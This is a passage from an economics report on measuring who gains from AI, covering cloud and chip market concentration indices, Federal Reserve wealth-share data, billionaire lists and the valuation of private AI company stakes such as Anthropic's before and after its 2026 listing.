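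A cloud customer in one country may use servers in another and pay a company in a third. Statisticians usually cannot find out where the computing took place, so official guidance from 2025, cited by Bontadini and colleagues, recommends recording the payments. A parent company's worldwide accounts are more useful for following the owners' gains, because they combine all its subsidiaries, and moving profit between them does not change the group's pre-tax profit.

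## What does market concentration reveal about who gains?

Market concentration statistics show which companies are winning customers, but not which people receive the money. They can also fall while AI makes a few companies much richer. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, the three largest cloud companies lost a little market share but increased their combined sales by about half.

### Measuring concentration in the cloud market

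The simplest measure is the combined market share of the four largest firms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) uses every firm in the market. It squares each market share and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of all firms' market shares. With shares in percent, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal firms score 100. Because of the squaring, one firm with 30% of the market adds 900 points, while three firms with 10% each together add 300. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

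Data on the market for cloud computing, where businesses rent computing power and storage, are unusually good. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports worldwide market shares compiled by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm.

| Company | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 | Points added to the HHI, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% | 361 |
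| Google | 13% | 16% | 256 |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% | 16 |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% | 16 |
| SpaceX | Not listed | 3% | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | Not listed | 2% each | 12 |

A dozen companies with about 1% each add about 12 points, which brings the HHI to about 1,360. A year earlier, the five largest companies alone contributed 1,435 points, so the market became less concentrated. The combined share of the four largest companies fell from 66% to 65%.

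But the cloud market grew by 55%, to $168 billion in the quarter. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 63% of a $107 billion market a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Their combined sales therefore rose from about $67 billion to about $102 billion, growth that an index built from market shares cannot measure.

The HHI also depends on who counts as a competitor. Suppose a bank will consider only Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Their shares of this narrower market are 40%, 29%, 25% and 6%, and the HHI is about 3,100. Now suppose instead that companies can easily run their own servers, and spend as much on them as on the cloud. If the market includes that spending, every cloud company's share of the whole cloud market halves, and that market's HHI drops to a quarter of its original level, about 340. The market can therefore appear highly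 concentrated or very competitive with the same sales. In 2022, IEEE ComSoc's *Synergy* reported that the three leaders had 72% of public cloud services, a larger share than they had of the cloud market as a whole.

### Chips, models and applications

The market for AI chips is far more concentrated than the cloud market. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a brief summary of data from the research group Epoch AI, puts Nvidia's share of total AI computing power above 60%. That share alone adds at least 3,600 points to the HHI. The figure dates from January, and competition has grown since. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom doubled the computing power of the Google-designed chips it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026.

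Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google has about a quarter of all the capacity sold since 2022. If the other four split the remaining 46% equally, the HHI would be about 1,150, and any less equal split would make it higher. These ownership figures rest partly on judgment. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among them.

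Revenue shares for AI models are harder to calculate, because Google and Meta do not report their models' revenue separately. The computing capacity each developer uses is a rough substitute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip:

| Developer | Capacity used | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
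| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

The HHI among these five is about 2,220. DeepMind's range could put it anywhere from first to third, but that uncertainty alone would move the HHI only between about 2,200 and 2,450. Whether the HHI covers only these five or all AI computing matters much more. Epoch AI finds that leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. If the five used 40% of it, they would contribute only about 355 points to an HHI for all AI computing. The top developers' share is worth tracking because Epoch AI thinks it could become much larger within a few years.

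The apparent winners also differ depending on whether we measure who uses computing hardware or who owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a rise in their use of computing could benefit the hardware's owners before it benefited their own shareholders.

Data are weakest for applications, because software companies often sell AI as a feature of a larger product and their accounts seldom separate the two. Bontadini and colleagues' figure of $72 billion for 2025 also includes models and cloud computing. Anthropic's revenue is similarly hard to divide between layers. Its 2% share of the cloud market is worth about $3.4 billion a quarter, a fifth of the $17 billion it reported. Synergy presumably classes the rest as something other than cloud infrastructure or counts it under the companies that resell Claude.

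### Concentration in hiring

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, traced moves between employers in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The 10% of firms that attracted the most AI workers received 55.8% of AI workers' moves in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The equivalent figure for other workers stayed near 83%, so AI hiring was becoming closer to other hiring in how concentrated it was. Part of the rise may be mechanical, because the firms listed cannot differ much when most of them hire only one or two AI workers.

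The leading firms also changed more often in AI hiring than in other hiring. In the United States, 72.6% of the most central firms in the AI hiring network kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% in the network for other workers. High concentration in a single year is therefore poor evidence that the same companies will collect the returns for decades.

### Which figures arrive first

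The Census Bureau's economic census, the official source for US industry concentration, covers years ending in 2 and 7. The newest one covers 2022, almost all of which preceded ChatGPT's release. The bureau takes roughly three years to publish the shares of the largest firms, so figures for 2027 should arrive around 2030. Even those will mix AI developers' sales with those of other software or data companies, because the industry codes have no category for AI models.

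| Measure | Newest period | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 | Current trading day | None |
| Listed companies' revenue and profit | Q3 2026 | Weeks |
| Cloud market shares | Q3 2026 | Five weeks |
| Ownership of AI chips | Q4 2025 | Three months or more |
| Computing used by AI developers | December 2025 | Eight months |
| Industry concentration in the economic census | 2022 | Three years, once every five years |

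The S&P 500 is an index of large US companies, weighted by market value. According to Carlson's *It's a Concentrated World* (2026), its ten largest members made up almost 40% of its value in September 2026, compared with 17% in 2015. They also earned almost 40% of the index's profits, so investors' enthusiasm alone does not explain their weight.

The top ten's weight hardly changed while AI revenue grew fastest. It had already reached almost 40% by mid-2025, a level last seen in the mid-1960s, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices. It peaked in early November 2025 and then fell below 40%, according to Indexology Blog's *Examining diversification and depth in mega caps* (2026). Chase's *Economic outlook* puts it at about 38% at the end of June 2026.

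*Is the S&P 500 still diversified?* (Greenberg, 2026) gives a record 43% two weeks later. Concentration cannot have risen that much, because the index was almost flat in July and the average stock did better than the index. The sources must be counting differently. Anyone tracking this measure should take every figure from the same provider, since switching could create a false jump of five points.

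From January to July 2026, the S&P 500 rose 10.1% but its fifty largest companies rose only 3.0%, according to S&P Global's *2026年7月の米国株式市場の振り返り* (2026). Those figures imply that the fifty companies' combined weight in the index fell by about 6% of its previous level. Investors were nervous about how much the big cloud companies were spending on AI. US profits surged over the same months, and Anthropic grew quickly but was still private and therefore outside the index. Market concentration can also reflect gains unrelated to AI, since Berkshire Hathaway and the drugmaker Eli Lilly are among the dozen US companies worth over $1 trillion.

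Stock concentration may be a better sign of AI gains in smaller countries. Carlson notes that two stocks make up almost half of South Korea's market. These are presumably Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory chips for AI servers.

### Superstar firms

Concentration could lower the labor share without any company replacing a worker. David Autor and four coauthors argue in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020) that globalization and new technology help the most productive firms win customers from the rest. Those firms need fewer workers for each dollar of output, so the national labor share falls as they grow.

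Suppose the superstars in an industry pay 40% of their value added to workers, and ordinary firms pay 70%. If the superstars produce 20% of the industry's value added, the industry's labor share is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 70% = 64%. If they grow to produce 50%, the labor share falls to 55%, even though no firm has changed the share it pays to workers.

Autor and coauthors tested this with US economic census data from 1982 to 2012. The four largest firms' share of sales rose from 38% to 43% in the average manufacturing industry, and from about 15% to 30% in retail. The labor share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. Most of the fall came from sales moving between firms, as the theory predicts. The correlation does not prove that concentration caused the fall, since one technology could have caused both.

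AI developers may not fit the superstar pattern. Anthropic has annual revenue of about $13 million per employee, so it looks like an extreme superstar. But if its staff's share awards count as pay, its labor share could be very high in some years. The superstar effect may be clearer among companies that use AI to win customers with few extra staff.

### The dispute over markups

A firm's markup is its price divided by its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. A rise in markups would suggest that dominant firms were using their position to charge more. Concentration can also rise when firms gain market share by cutting prices, so a rise in concentration alone would not suggest this.

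Firms do not publish their marginal costs, so economists estimate markups from accounts. The usual formula is

markup = θ × sales / variable cost

where θ is the percentage rise in output when the firm uses 1% more of its variable inputs, such as materials and production labor. Using this method on listed US companies, Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger (2020) estimated that the average price was 21% above marginal cost in 1980 and 61% above it in 2016. The increase came mainly from firms that already had high markups, while the median firm's markup barely changed.

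James Traina (2018) objected that the estimate left out marketing and management costs, which had become a larger part of companies' spending. When he counted these as variable costs, most of the increase disappeared. De Loecker and coauthors regard much of this spending as overhead, which does not belong in marginal cost because a firm must pay it however many units it sells.

The same problem is severe for AI. Suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 on the computing to produce them. It sells a billion of these million-token units and spends $7 billion on research and training. Its markup is 10/4, or 2.5, yet it loses $1 billion. If an analyst treated research and training as variable costs and set θ to 1, the estimated markup would be 10/11, or 0.91. Training a single model is a fixed cost, but a developer that stopped training new ones would soon lose its customers,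 so the markup of 2.5 greatly overstates what its owners can keep. This ambiguity makes markups a poor early indicator of AI-driven concentration.

### Will AI markets stay concentrated?

High fixed costs favor large developers. If a model costs $5 billion to develop and $2 per million tokens to run, a developer that sells a billion of these million-token units has an average cost of $7 per unit. One that sells five billion has an average cost of $3 and can undercut it. Chips are also expensive and scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will reach $770 billion in 2026 and pass $1 trillion in 2027, and very few others can compete at that scale.

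However, open models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026. A developer that charges far more than the cost of running its model therefore risks losing customers quickly. According to Epoch AI, the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Bontadini and colleagues found a much slower fall of 38.5% a year because they followed the prices of new models as they came out. Customers who are satisfied with last year's performance therefore gain far more from falling prices than those who need the newest model.

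Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, build a model in which this difference determines what happens to inequality. AI gives every worker the same first draft, which helps novices most and makes skill less valuable. The value moves to things AI cannot copy, such as private data, computing capacity and distribution networks. If AI is proprietary, the firms that own these assets earn more than their rivals and share part of the profit with their staff, so pay gaps between firms widen. If AI is a cheap commodity, the leveling effect can dominate. Chen and Meng acknowledge that the model cannot settle which is happening. The direction of its overall result depends heavily on a change in the Gini that they supplied as a target.

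The case for lasting concentration is stronger for chips and data centers than for models. Open models put pressure on developers' prices, but they run on the same kinds of hardware. Cheaper models could increase demand for chips and move profit from developers to their suppliers.

### From companies to households

Imagine a country of 1,000 households, each with $60,000 in wages. Four AI companies have market shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, so the HHI is 3,000. Together they make $10 million in profit, divided in the same proportions, and pay it all out to their owners. In one version of the country, pension funds that cover every household equally own most of each company:

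| Owner | Stake in each company | Total received | Per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension funds for all 1,000 households | 90% | $9 million | $9,000 |
| Four founders, one per company | 10% | $1 million | $250,000 on average |

In the other version, the founders have kept almost everything:

| Owner | Stake in each company | Total received | Per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension funds for all 1,000 households | 10% | $1 million | $1,000 |
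| Four founders, one per company | 90% | $9 million | $2.25 million on average |

The HHI is 3,000 in both countries, but the Gini coefficient is 0.014 in the country with wide ownership and 0.128 in the one with founder ownership. The four founders' households receive 1.8% of all income in the first country and 13.2% in the second.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a monopoly, 90% owned by the pension funds, had earned the same $10 million. The HHI would have been 10,000 and the Gini about 0.014. If four founder-owned rivals then replaced it, the HHI would fall by 70% and the Gini would rise ninefold.

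Actual ownership lies between these extremes. Many Americans own shares in the largest companies through retirement funds, but the richest 10% own 87% of the stock market, according to Carlson. Ownership of newer companies can be much more concentrated. Anthropic's 2% share of the cloud market adds four points to that market's HHI, but its employees' shares and options were worth more than $270 billion on the first day of trading.

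## How soon do wealth shares record gains in listed shares?

When a listed company's share price rises, billionaire lists show the gain the same day. The official US wealth shares include it about eleven weeks after the quarter ends, which is fast for an inequality statistic. Between surveys, the Federal Reserve estimates these wealth shares mainly from total asset values, so they can show that a stock market boom has enriched the top 0.1% but not whether the owners of AI companies gained more than other shareholders.

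### From a three-yearly survey to a quarterly figure

The Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts (DFA) combine two sources. The Financial Accounts are quarterly national balance sheets, which give the total value of each kind of asset and debt that households hold, but not who holds it. The Survey of Consumer Finances asks a few thousand families what they own and owe, but only every three years. Batty, Bricker and colleagues (2020), in *The Distributional Financial Accounts of the United States*, describe how Fed staff join the two:

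1. They make the categories match. For example, the survey does not ask what a traditional pension is worth, so they estimate its value from the benefits a family expects.
2. They estimate what each wealth group held in the quarters without a survey.
3. They calculate each group's percentage of each asset and apply it to the national total.

The second step matters most for an early warning. For each group and each asset, the staff fit a statistical relationship between past survey results and figures available every quarter, such as the national total for that asset, the S&P 500 and house prices. For quarters between two surveys, they adjust the estimates to agree with both surveys. After the latest survey they can only extrapolate, carrying forward the last known gap between the model and the survey.

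Suppose a survey found that the top 1% owned $20 trillion of the $40 trillion of shares that households held, or 50%. Three years later, the national total is $60 trillion, but no households have been surveyed since. If the top 1%'s holdings have usually grown a little faster than the total, the model might estimate that the group now owns 52%, and the Fed would report holdings of $31.2 trillion.

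Batty and colleagues tested the method by leaving out one survey at a time and estimating that year from the surveys on either side. The estimates of the top 1%'s share of wealth were off by between 0.7 and 1.5 percentage points. They regard this as an upper bound on the likely error between surveys, because the test leaves a gap of six years between surveys instead of the usual three. The result is less reassuring for the newest quarter, which has no later survey to correct it. In another test, they used only data available in early 2009 to estimate wealth at the bottom of the stock market crash. The estimate showed a sharp fall in the top 1%'s wealth, but understated the fall by about $1 trillion, or 5% of the group's wealth before the recession.

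The survey excludes the 400 people on Forbes magazine's list of the richest Americans, to protect their privacy. Fed staff reweight the survey, changing how many households each respondent represents, so that the results include the wealth of the Forbes 400. Other rich families therefore stand in for the founders of the largest companies and probably own a wider mix of assets than they do.

The Fed published the figures for the second quarter of 2026 on September 18, eleven weeks after the quarter ended. It published those for the third quarter of 2025 in January 2026, after the government shutdown and fifteen weeks after the quarter ended. Each figure measures wealth at the end of a quarter, so the data miss any gain that appears and disappears within the quarter. Anthropic's listing should enter the data in March 2027, with the shares valued at their price on December 31, 2026.

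### The record shares of 2026

The top 1% of households held 32.5% of household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, up from 31.7% a quarter earlier and 31.1% a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*. The top 0.1%, or 136,779 households, held about 15%. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1%* shows that this group held 13.6% at the end of 2023 and 14.0% at the end of 2024.

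Osmonbekov (2026), in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, compared the top 0.1% with the rest of the top 1%:

| Group | Wealth, end of 2019 | Wealth, Q2 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | $13.4 trillion | $27.9 trillion | 108% |
| Rest of the top 1% | $19.3 trillion | $32.5 trillion | 68% |

*The Gap Between the Rich and the Very, Very Rich* (Ensign and Lahart, 2026) reports that about $10 trillion of the top 0.1%'s gain came from stocks and mutual funds.

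The top 1%'s share has risen much less than these dollar amounts might suggest, because other households also became wealthier. *The Distributional Financial Accounts* (Batty, Briggs and colleagues, 2019) put the share at about 31% in the first quarter of 2019, although the Fed has since revised its estimates for that period.

The average household in the top 0.1% now has 7.7 times as much wealth as the average household in the rest of the top 1%, the highest since the data began in 1989. But the ratio also reached 6.5 in early 1998, during the dot-com boom, and climbed from about 5 to 6.3 between 2003 and 2007. The ratio therefore normally rises during a stock market boom, whether or not AI is driving it.

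### A year of gains and a quarter of losses

Two Federal Reserve series published in June 2026 show how much of the top 0.1%'s recent gain came from shares: *Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1% (99.9th to 100th Wealth Percentiles)* and *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*. The table gives each quarter's change in trillions of dollars.

| Quarter | Net worth | Corporate equities and mutual funds |
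|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | +1.10 | +1.00 |
| Q3 2025 | +1.19 | +1.02 |
| Q4 2025 | +0.45 | +0.37 |
| Q1 2026 | −0.14 | −0.35 |
| Whole year | +2.59 | +2.03 |

Equities and funds account for 78% of the year's increase. The figures do not separate higher prices from new purchases, and the households in the group change from quarter to quarter.

Both series fell in the first quarter of 2026, so an analyst who relied on the newest quarter might have concluded in June that concentration was reversing. But in the second quarter, the value of shares that all households held, directly or through funds and pensions, rose by $10.7 trillion, according to Megaw (2026), in *Oregon’s Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains*. The top 0.1% gained roughly $2.8 trillion, more than in the previous four quarters combined. AI companies' revenue grew quickly in both quarters.

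A broad rise in share prices can also cause a false alarm, because it raises the top 0.1%'s share of wealth. Equities and funds make up 53% of the top 0.1%'s net worth. For households as a whole, stocks were about 33% of wealth at the end of 2025, a record, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth*. If every share price rose by 10%, the top 0.1%'s wealth would grow by 5.3% and total wealth by 3.3%. A top share of 14.5% would become 14.8%, even if the rise in prices had nothing to do with AI.

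The equity category also covers privately held corporations, as the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* made clear in June 2026. Until then, the Fed had used the label "private businesses" for a separate category that contains only unincorporated businesses, such as partnerships. Many readers must have assumed that unlisted companies like Anthropic belonged there. The equity category also includes mutual funds that hold bonds, but it excludes shares inside pension plans. The $2.03 trillion is therefore not a pure measure of gains in listed shares, and part of it depends on how the Fed values unlisted companies.

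### Revisions and the new survey

In January 2026 the Federal Reserve put the top 1%'s share of wealth for the third quarter of 2025 at 31.7%. CBS News' *Wealth inequality in America just hit its widest gap* reported this as the highest since the data began in 1989. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) called it the highest since World War II, but the Fed's data don't go back far enough to show that. By September the Fed had revised the figure down to 31.5%.

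Larger revisions are possible. The International Business Times reported a share of 32.3% for the end of 2021. If 31.7% was a record four years later, the Fed must have since lowered the 2021 figure by at least 0.6 points. It changed its models in June 2023 and added the 2022 survey that December, and either change could have caused the revision.

Another such revision may come soon. The Fed published the results of its 2025 survey on October 9, 2026, three weeks after it published the record 32.5%, so that figure is still extrapolated from the 2022 survey. The Fed added the 2022 survey to the DFA two months after releasing it. If it keeps to that timetable, it will add the 2025 survey in December 2026, and the top shares for every quarter since late 2022 could change.

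The survey gives some reason to expect lower figures. *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the survey's summary describes wealth inequality as "little changed" between 2022 and 2025. But in the DFA, the top 1%'s share rose from 29.7% at the end of 2022 (March 2024 vintage) to 31.5% in the third quarter of 2025. Both could still be roughly right, since the survey excludes the Forbes 400. Bureaucracy Times also points out that the survey's tables show large losses for poorer families, including a 56% fall in median wealth for the bottom quarter. The size of the recent rise is uncertain until the Fed reconciles the two sources.

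As with the labor share, four-quarter changes within a single vintage are safer. The top 1%'s share rose 1.4 points over the year to the second quarter of 2026, seven times the revision to the third-quarter figure. But the rise is about the same size as the largest error in the leave-one-out test, although an error that persists from year to year would affect the level of the share more than its change.

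### How large an AI fortune must be to show up

Total household wealth in the DFA is about $186 trillion. (The often-quoted figure of $195.9 trillion comes from a balance sheet that also includes nonprofit organizations.) If the top 1% gained an amount X and nobody else gained or lost, its share would be

new share = (60.5 + X) / (186 + X)

with amounts in trillions of dollars. Even if the Anthropic staff's holdings of about $270 billion were all new wealth and all went to the top 1%, the group's share would rise by only 0.1 points, half of the revision described above. A rise of one full point would take about $2.8 trillion.

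The DFA would also credit much of such a gain to the wrong people. Eric Zwick, an economist whom Osmonbekov interviewed, noted that the Fed assumes every group holds the same mix of stocks. Suppose the top 0.1% owns a quarter of all household equity, and one AI company's value rises by $400 billion. The Fed's method would assign about $100 billion of the gain to the top 0.1%, whether a few founders owned the whole company or index funds owned it on behalf of millions of savers. Only a later survey could reveal the difference, and only if the surveyed families resembled the founders.

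In the quarters after a survey, the DFA's top shares therefore contain little information about ownership beyond what is in stock and house prices. An analyst could predict most of a quarter's change weeks before publication, and the Fed has released the code.

### Billionaire lists

Forbes and Bloomberg avoid this problem by estimating fortunes one person at a time. They value a founder's stake in a listed company by multiplying the number of shares, which company filings usually disclose, by the latest price. An analyst can therefore trace a gain to a particular company, which the DFA does not allow.

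| Measure | Coverage | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| Forbes real-time list | Billionaires worldwide, over 3,000 people | During trading hours |
| Bloomberg Billionaires Index | The world's 500 richest people | Every trading day |
| DFA | All US households, with the top 0.1% as the smallest group | Quarterly, after about eleven weeks |
| Survey of Consumer Finances | 4,367 families in 2025, excluding the Forbes 400 | Every three years |

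Lists that start at $1 billion include too few people to capture most AI wealth below the level of founders and large investors. Anthropic's employees hold about $51 million each on average, so almost none would appear on them. That average would have been enough for the top 0.1% in 2022, when the threshold was $45.8 million according to Ensign and Lahart. It is probably a little too low now, because the wealth of the top 0.1% has grown by about half since then.

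Debts are a second weakness. US companies must disclose how many shares their executives and directors have pledged as collateral, but not how much those people have borrowed. If a founder owns $20 billion of shares and has borrowed and spent $4 billion, a list that misses the loan overstates the fortune by a quarter. If the share price then falls by 30%, the founder's real net worth falls by 38%, from $16 billion to $10 billion.

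Tax records suggest that such errors can be large. Three IRS economists, Brian Raub, Barry Johnson and Joseph Newcomb, compared the estate tax returns of people who had been on the Forbes 400 with Forbes' estimates. The net worth on the returns averaged about half of what Forbes had estimated. Undisclosed debts explain part of the gap, but other factors make the tax figures artificially low, such as the discounts that estates claim on stakes that are hard to sell.

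The two lists also disagree. In January 2026 CBS News quoted Bloomberg's estimate of Elon Musk's wealth as $668 billion, while Forbes put it above $700 billion. Much of his wealth was then in SpaceX, which was not yet listed. For a founder whose wealth is mostly in listed shares, the daily change is more reliable than the level, because a constant error in estimating their debts cancels out.

### When wealth is a percentage of income

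The economist Gabriel Zucman uses the Forbes data to follow an even smaller group, the top 0.00001%, or about 19 American households. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that, by Zucman's estimate, their share of household wealth rose from 1.2% in 2023 to 1.8% in 2024. The series is very sensitive, as this increase of half in one year shows, but a few share prices can cause the whole of such a change.

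Zucman also expresses the group's wealth as a percentage of national income, and some reports mistake this for the group's share of income. The two are very different:

wealth as % of national income = share of wealth × (total wealth / national income)

US household wealth is about seven times national income, so a group with 1.8% of the wealth has wealth equal to about 12.6% of national income. This ratio is not an income share, since the ratio for all households together is about 700%. If the group's wealth earns 5% a year, its income from that wealth is only about 0.6% of national income, so reading the 12.6% as an income share overstates that income twentyfold.

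The ratio can also rise without any change in concentration. If everyone's wealth grew by 20% and incomes stayed the same, the ratio would rise from 12.6% to 15.1%, although the 19 households would still own 1.8% of total wealth. The share of wealth is therefore the better measure for tracking concentration.

### Is a price gain a return or a forecast?

For an owner who sells, a price gain is a return already received. For everyone who keeps their shares, it is mostly a forecast. In a simple model where a company's payouts grow at a constant rate,

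price = next year's payout / (required return − growth rate)

Suppose investors require 8% a year from a company that will pay out $10 billion next year, and they expect payouts to grow by 3% a year. The company is worth 10 / (0.08 − 0.03), or $200 billion. If news about AI raises expected growth to 5.5%, its value doubles to $400 billion before its earnings rise. Its value would also double if expected growth stayed at 3% but investors accepted a 5.5% return. In that case nobody expects the company to earn more than before, and an owner who never sells receives the same dividends.

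A rise in top wealth shares can therefore mean that investors expect AI profits to go to a small group, or only that they are paying more for the same profits. Daniel Greenwald, Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson tried to separate such causes in *How the Wealth Was Won*, which covers US companies from 1989 to 2017. They attributed roughly two-fifths of the rise in share values to a shift of income toward shareholders, mostly at workers' expense, and about a quarter to economic growth. Lower interest rates and a greater willingness to bear risk explained most of the rest. This suggests that only part of a typical stock market boom reflects concentration.

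Investors can also correctly predict a technology's growth but overestimate its owners' returns. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Over the next 25 years, internet traffic grew enormously and Cisco's annual revenue roughly tripled, but its share price did not regain its 2000 peak until December 2025.

The surge in the second quarter of 2026 also depends heavily on future profits. Households' shares gained $10.7 trillion while annual corporate profits rose by $384 billion, or about $28 of extra share value for each extra dollar of annual profit. For the extra profit alone to justify that price, investors who require an 8% annual return would have to expect that profit to grow by more than 4% a year forever, even if companies paid out all of it.

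## How should stakes in private AI companies be valued?

Until a company lists its shares, estimates of its owners' wealth depend heavily on the valuation method. A founder with 10% of a private company can appear to have $10 billion by one method and $10 million by another. This matters for an early warning because much of the wealth from AI, including that of Anthropic's staff, built up in companies whose shares had no daily market price. The most useful figure for an early indicator is the price in the latest funding round, discounted for ordinary shares.

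### Which developers still lack a market price

Of the five leading developers whose computing use Epoch AI estimates, only OpenAI still has no stock market price. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories belong to companies that listed long ago. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, raised a record $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, and Anthropic broke that record in November with $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Two days after its debut, Anthropic was worth about $1.6 trillion (Dina, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, 2026).

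OpenAI put its own value at $852 billion in March and filed for a listing in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO* (2026). By September its chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public", and the listing had slipped to 2027 (interview in Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). The company then sought $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but too few were interested. It now wants up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Because $1.4 trillion and $1.25 trillion are only asking prices, $852 billion is the better estimate until somebody pays $1.25 trillion.

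### One company at many prices

A post-money valuation is the price of a company's newest shares multiplied by its total number of shares, so it includes the money investors have just put in. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion in the spring of 2026 at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. The investors therefore valued the existing business at $900 billion.

US tax rules also require private companies that grant stock options to have their ordinary shares appraised, a process known as a 409A valuation. Smalera (2026) explains in *Anthropic's tender priced at $350B. The market said $1T* that appraisers consider the latest funding round, similar listed companies, cash flow forecasts and recent deals in the company's shares, but typically ignore anonymous trades. They update the figure once a year, or sooner after a major event. Outsiders seldom see the result. The average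 exercise price of Anthropic's options, $2.91, does not indicate the company's value in 2026, because it largely reflects appraisals from when the company was far smaller.

In an employee share sale, or tender offer, the company decides who may buy and sell, and negotiates the price with investors who often already own shares. On a secondary market, existing shareholders sell to outsiders through brokers. Once the company is listed on a stock exchange, anyone can bid.

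| 2026 | Type of price | Implied value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| February | Post-money valuation | $380 billion |
| April | Employee share sale | $350 billion |
| April | Offers from outside investors | $800 billion |
| Early May | Secondary market | Over $1 trillion |
| May | Post-money valuation | $965 billion |
| July | Secondary market | $1.2 trillion |
| September | Pre-listing trading | Over $2 trillion |
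| November 19 | Offer price at the listing | About $1.5 trillion |

Smalera argues that the employee sale did not set a market price, because only a chosen group could bid. Many employees refused to sell at $350 billion, and within about a month the secondary market valued the company at almost three times as much. The argument is reasonable, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because some of the increase was a response to news. Days after the sale closed, Anthropic disclosed that its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Smalera also works for Augment, which makes money from trading in private shares.

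Secondary prices have the opposite weakness. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reports that brokers could find almost no one willing to sell Anthropic shares in July. In such a thin market, a few eager buyers can push up the price. In September, *Anthropic’s value for IPO reaches around $2tn due to the AI boom* (Kitson, 2026) reported a value of over $2 trillion, about a third above the value at which Anthropic sold shares two months later (Scripps News, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*).

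Even a listed company's value depends on which shares an analyst counts. Cameron reports that Anthropic's value passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading and closed at $1.27 trillion, a fall of more than a third. But the share price fell only 15%, from a high of $114.99 to $97.17, so the two values must use different share counts, at least 17.4 billion for the first and 13.1 billion for the second. The difference is probably employees' options and awards, plus the shares Amazon could receive for its convertible notes.

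The same problem affects private valuations. Anthropic's spring price, adjusted for a later stock split, was $58.90 a share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026) multiplies that price by 16.94 billion shares, including all those that options and notes could create, and gets a value $33 billion above the official post-money figure.

### Why investors' shares are worth more than a founder's

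Investors in private companies usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack. The most common is a right to get their money back first if the company is sold cheaply. Imagine that investors pay $10 billion for 10% of a company, which gives it a post-money valuation of $100 billion. The company will later sell for either $5 billion or $150 billion, with equal probability. (For simplicity, the example ignores interest.)

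| Sale price | New investors, 10% | Everyone else, 90% |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | Nothing |
| $150 billion | $15 billion | $135 billion |
| Average | $10 billion | $67.5 billion |

The investors paid a fair price, since their stake is worth $10 billion on average. But the whole company is worth only $77.5 billion, so the post-money valuation overstates its value by 29%. A founder's 10% in ordinary shares is worth $7.5 billion.

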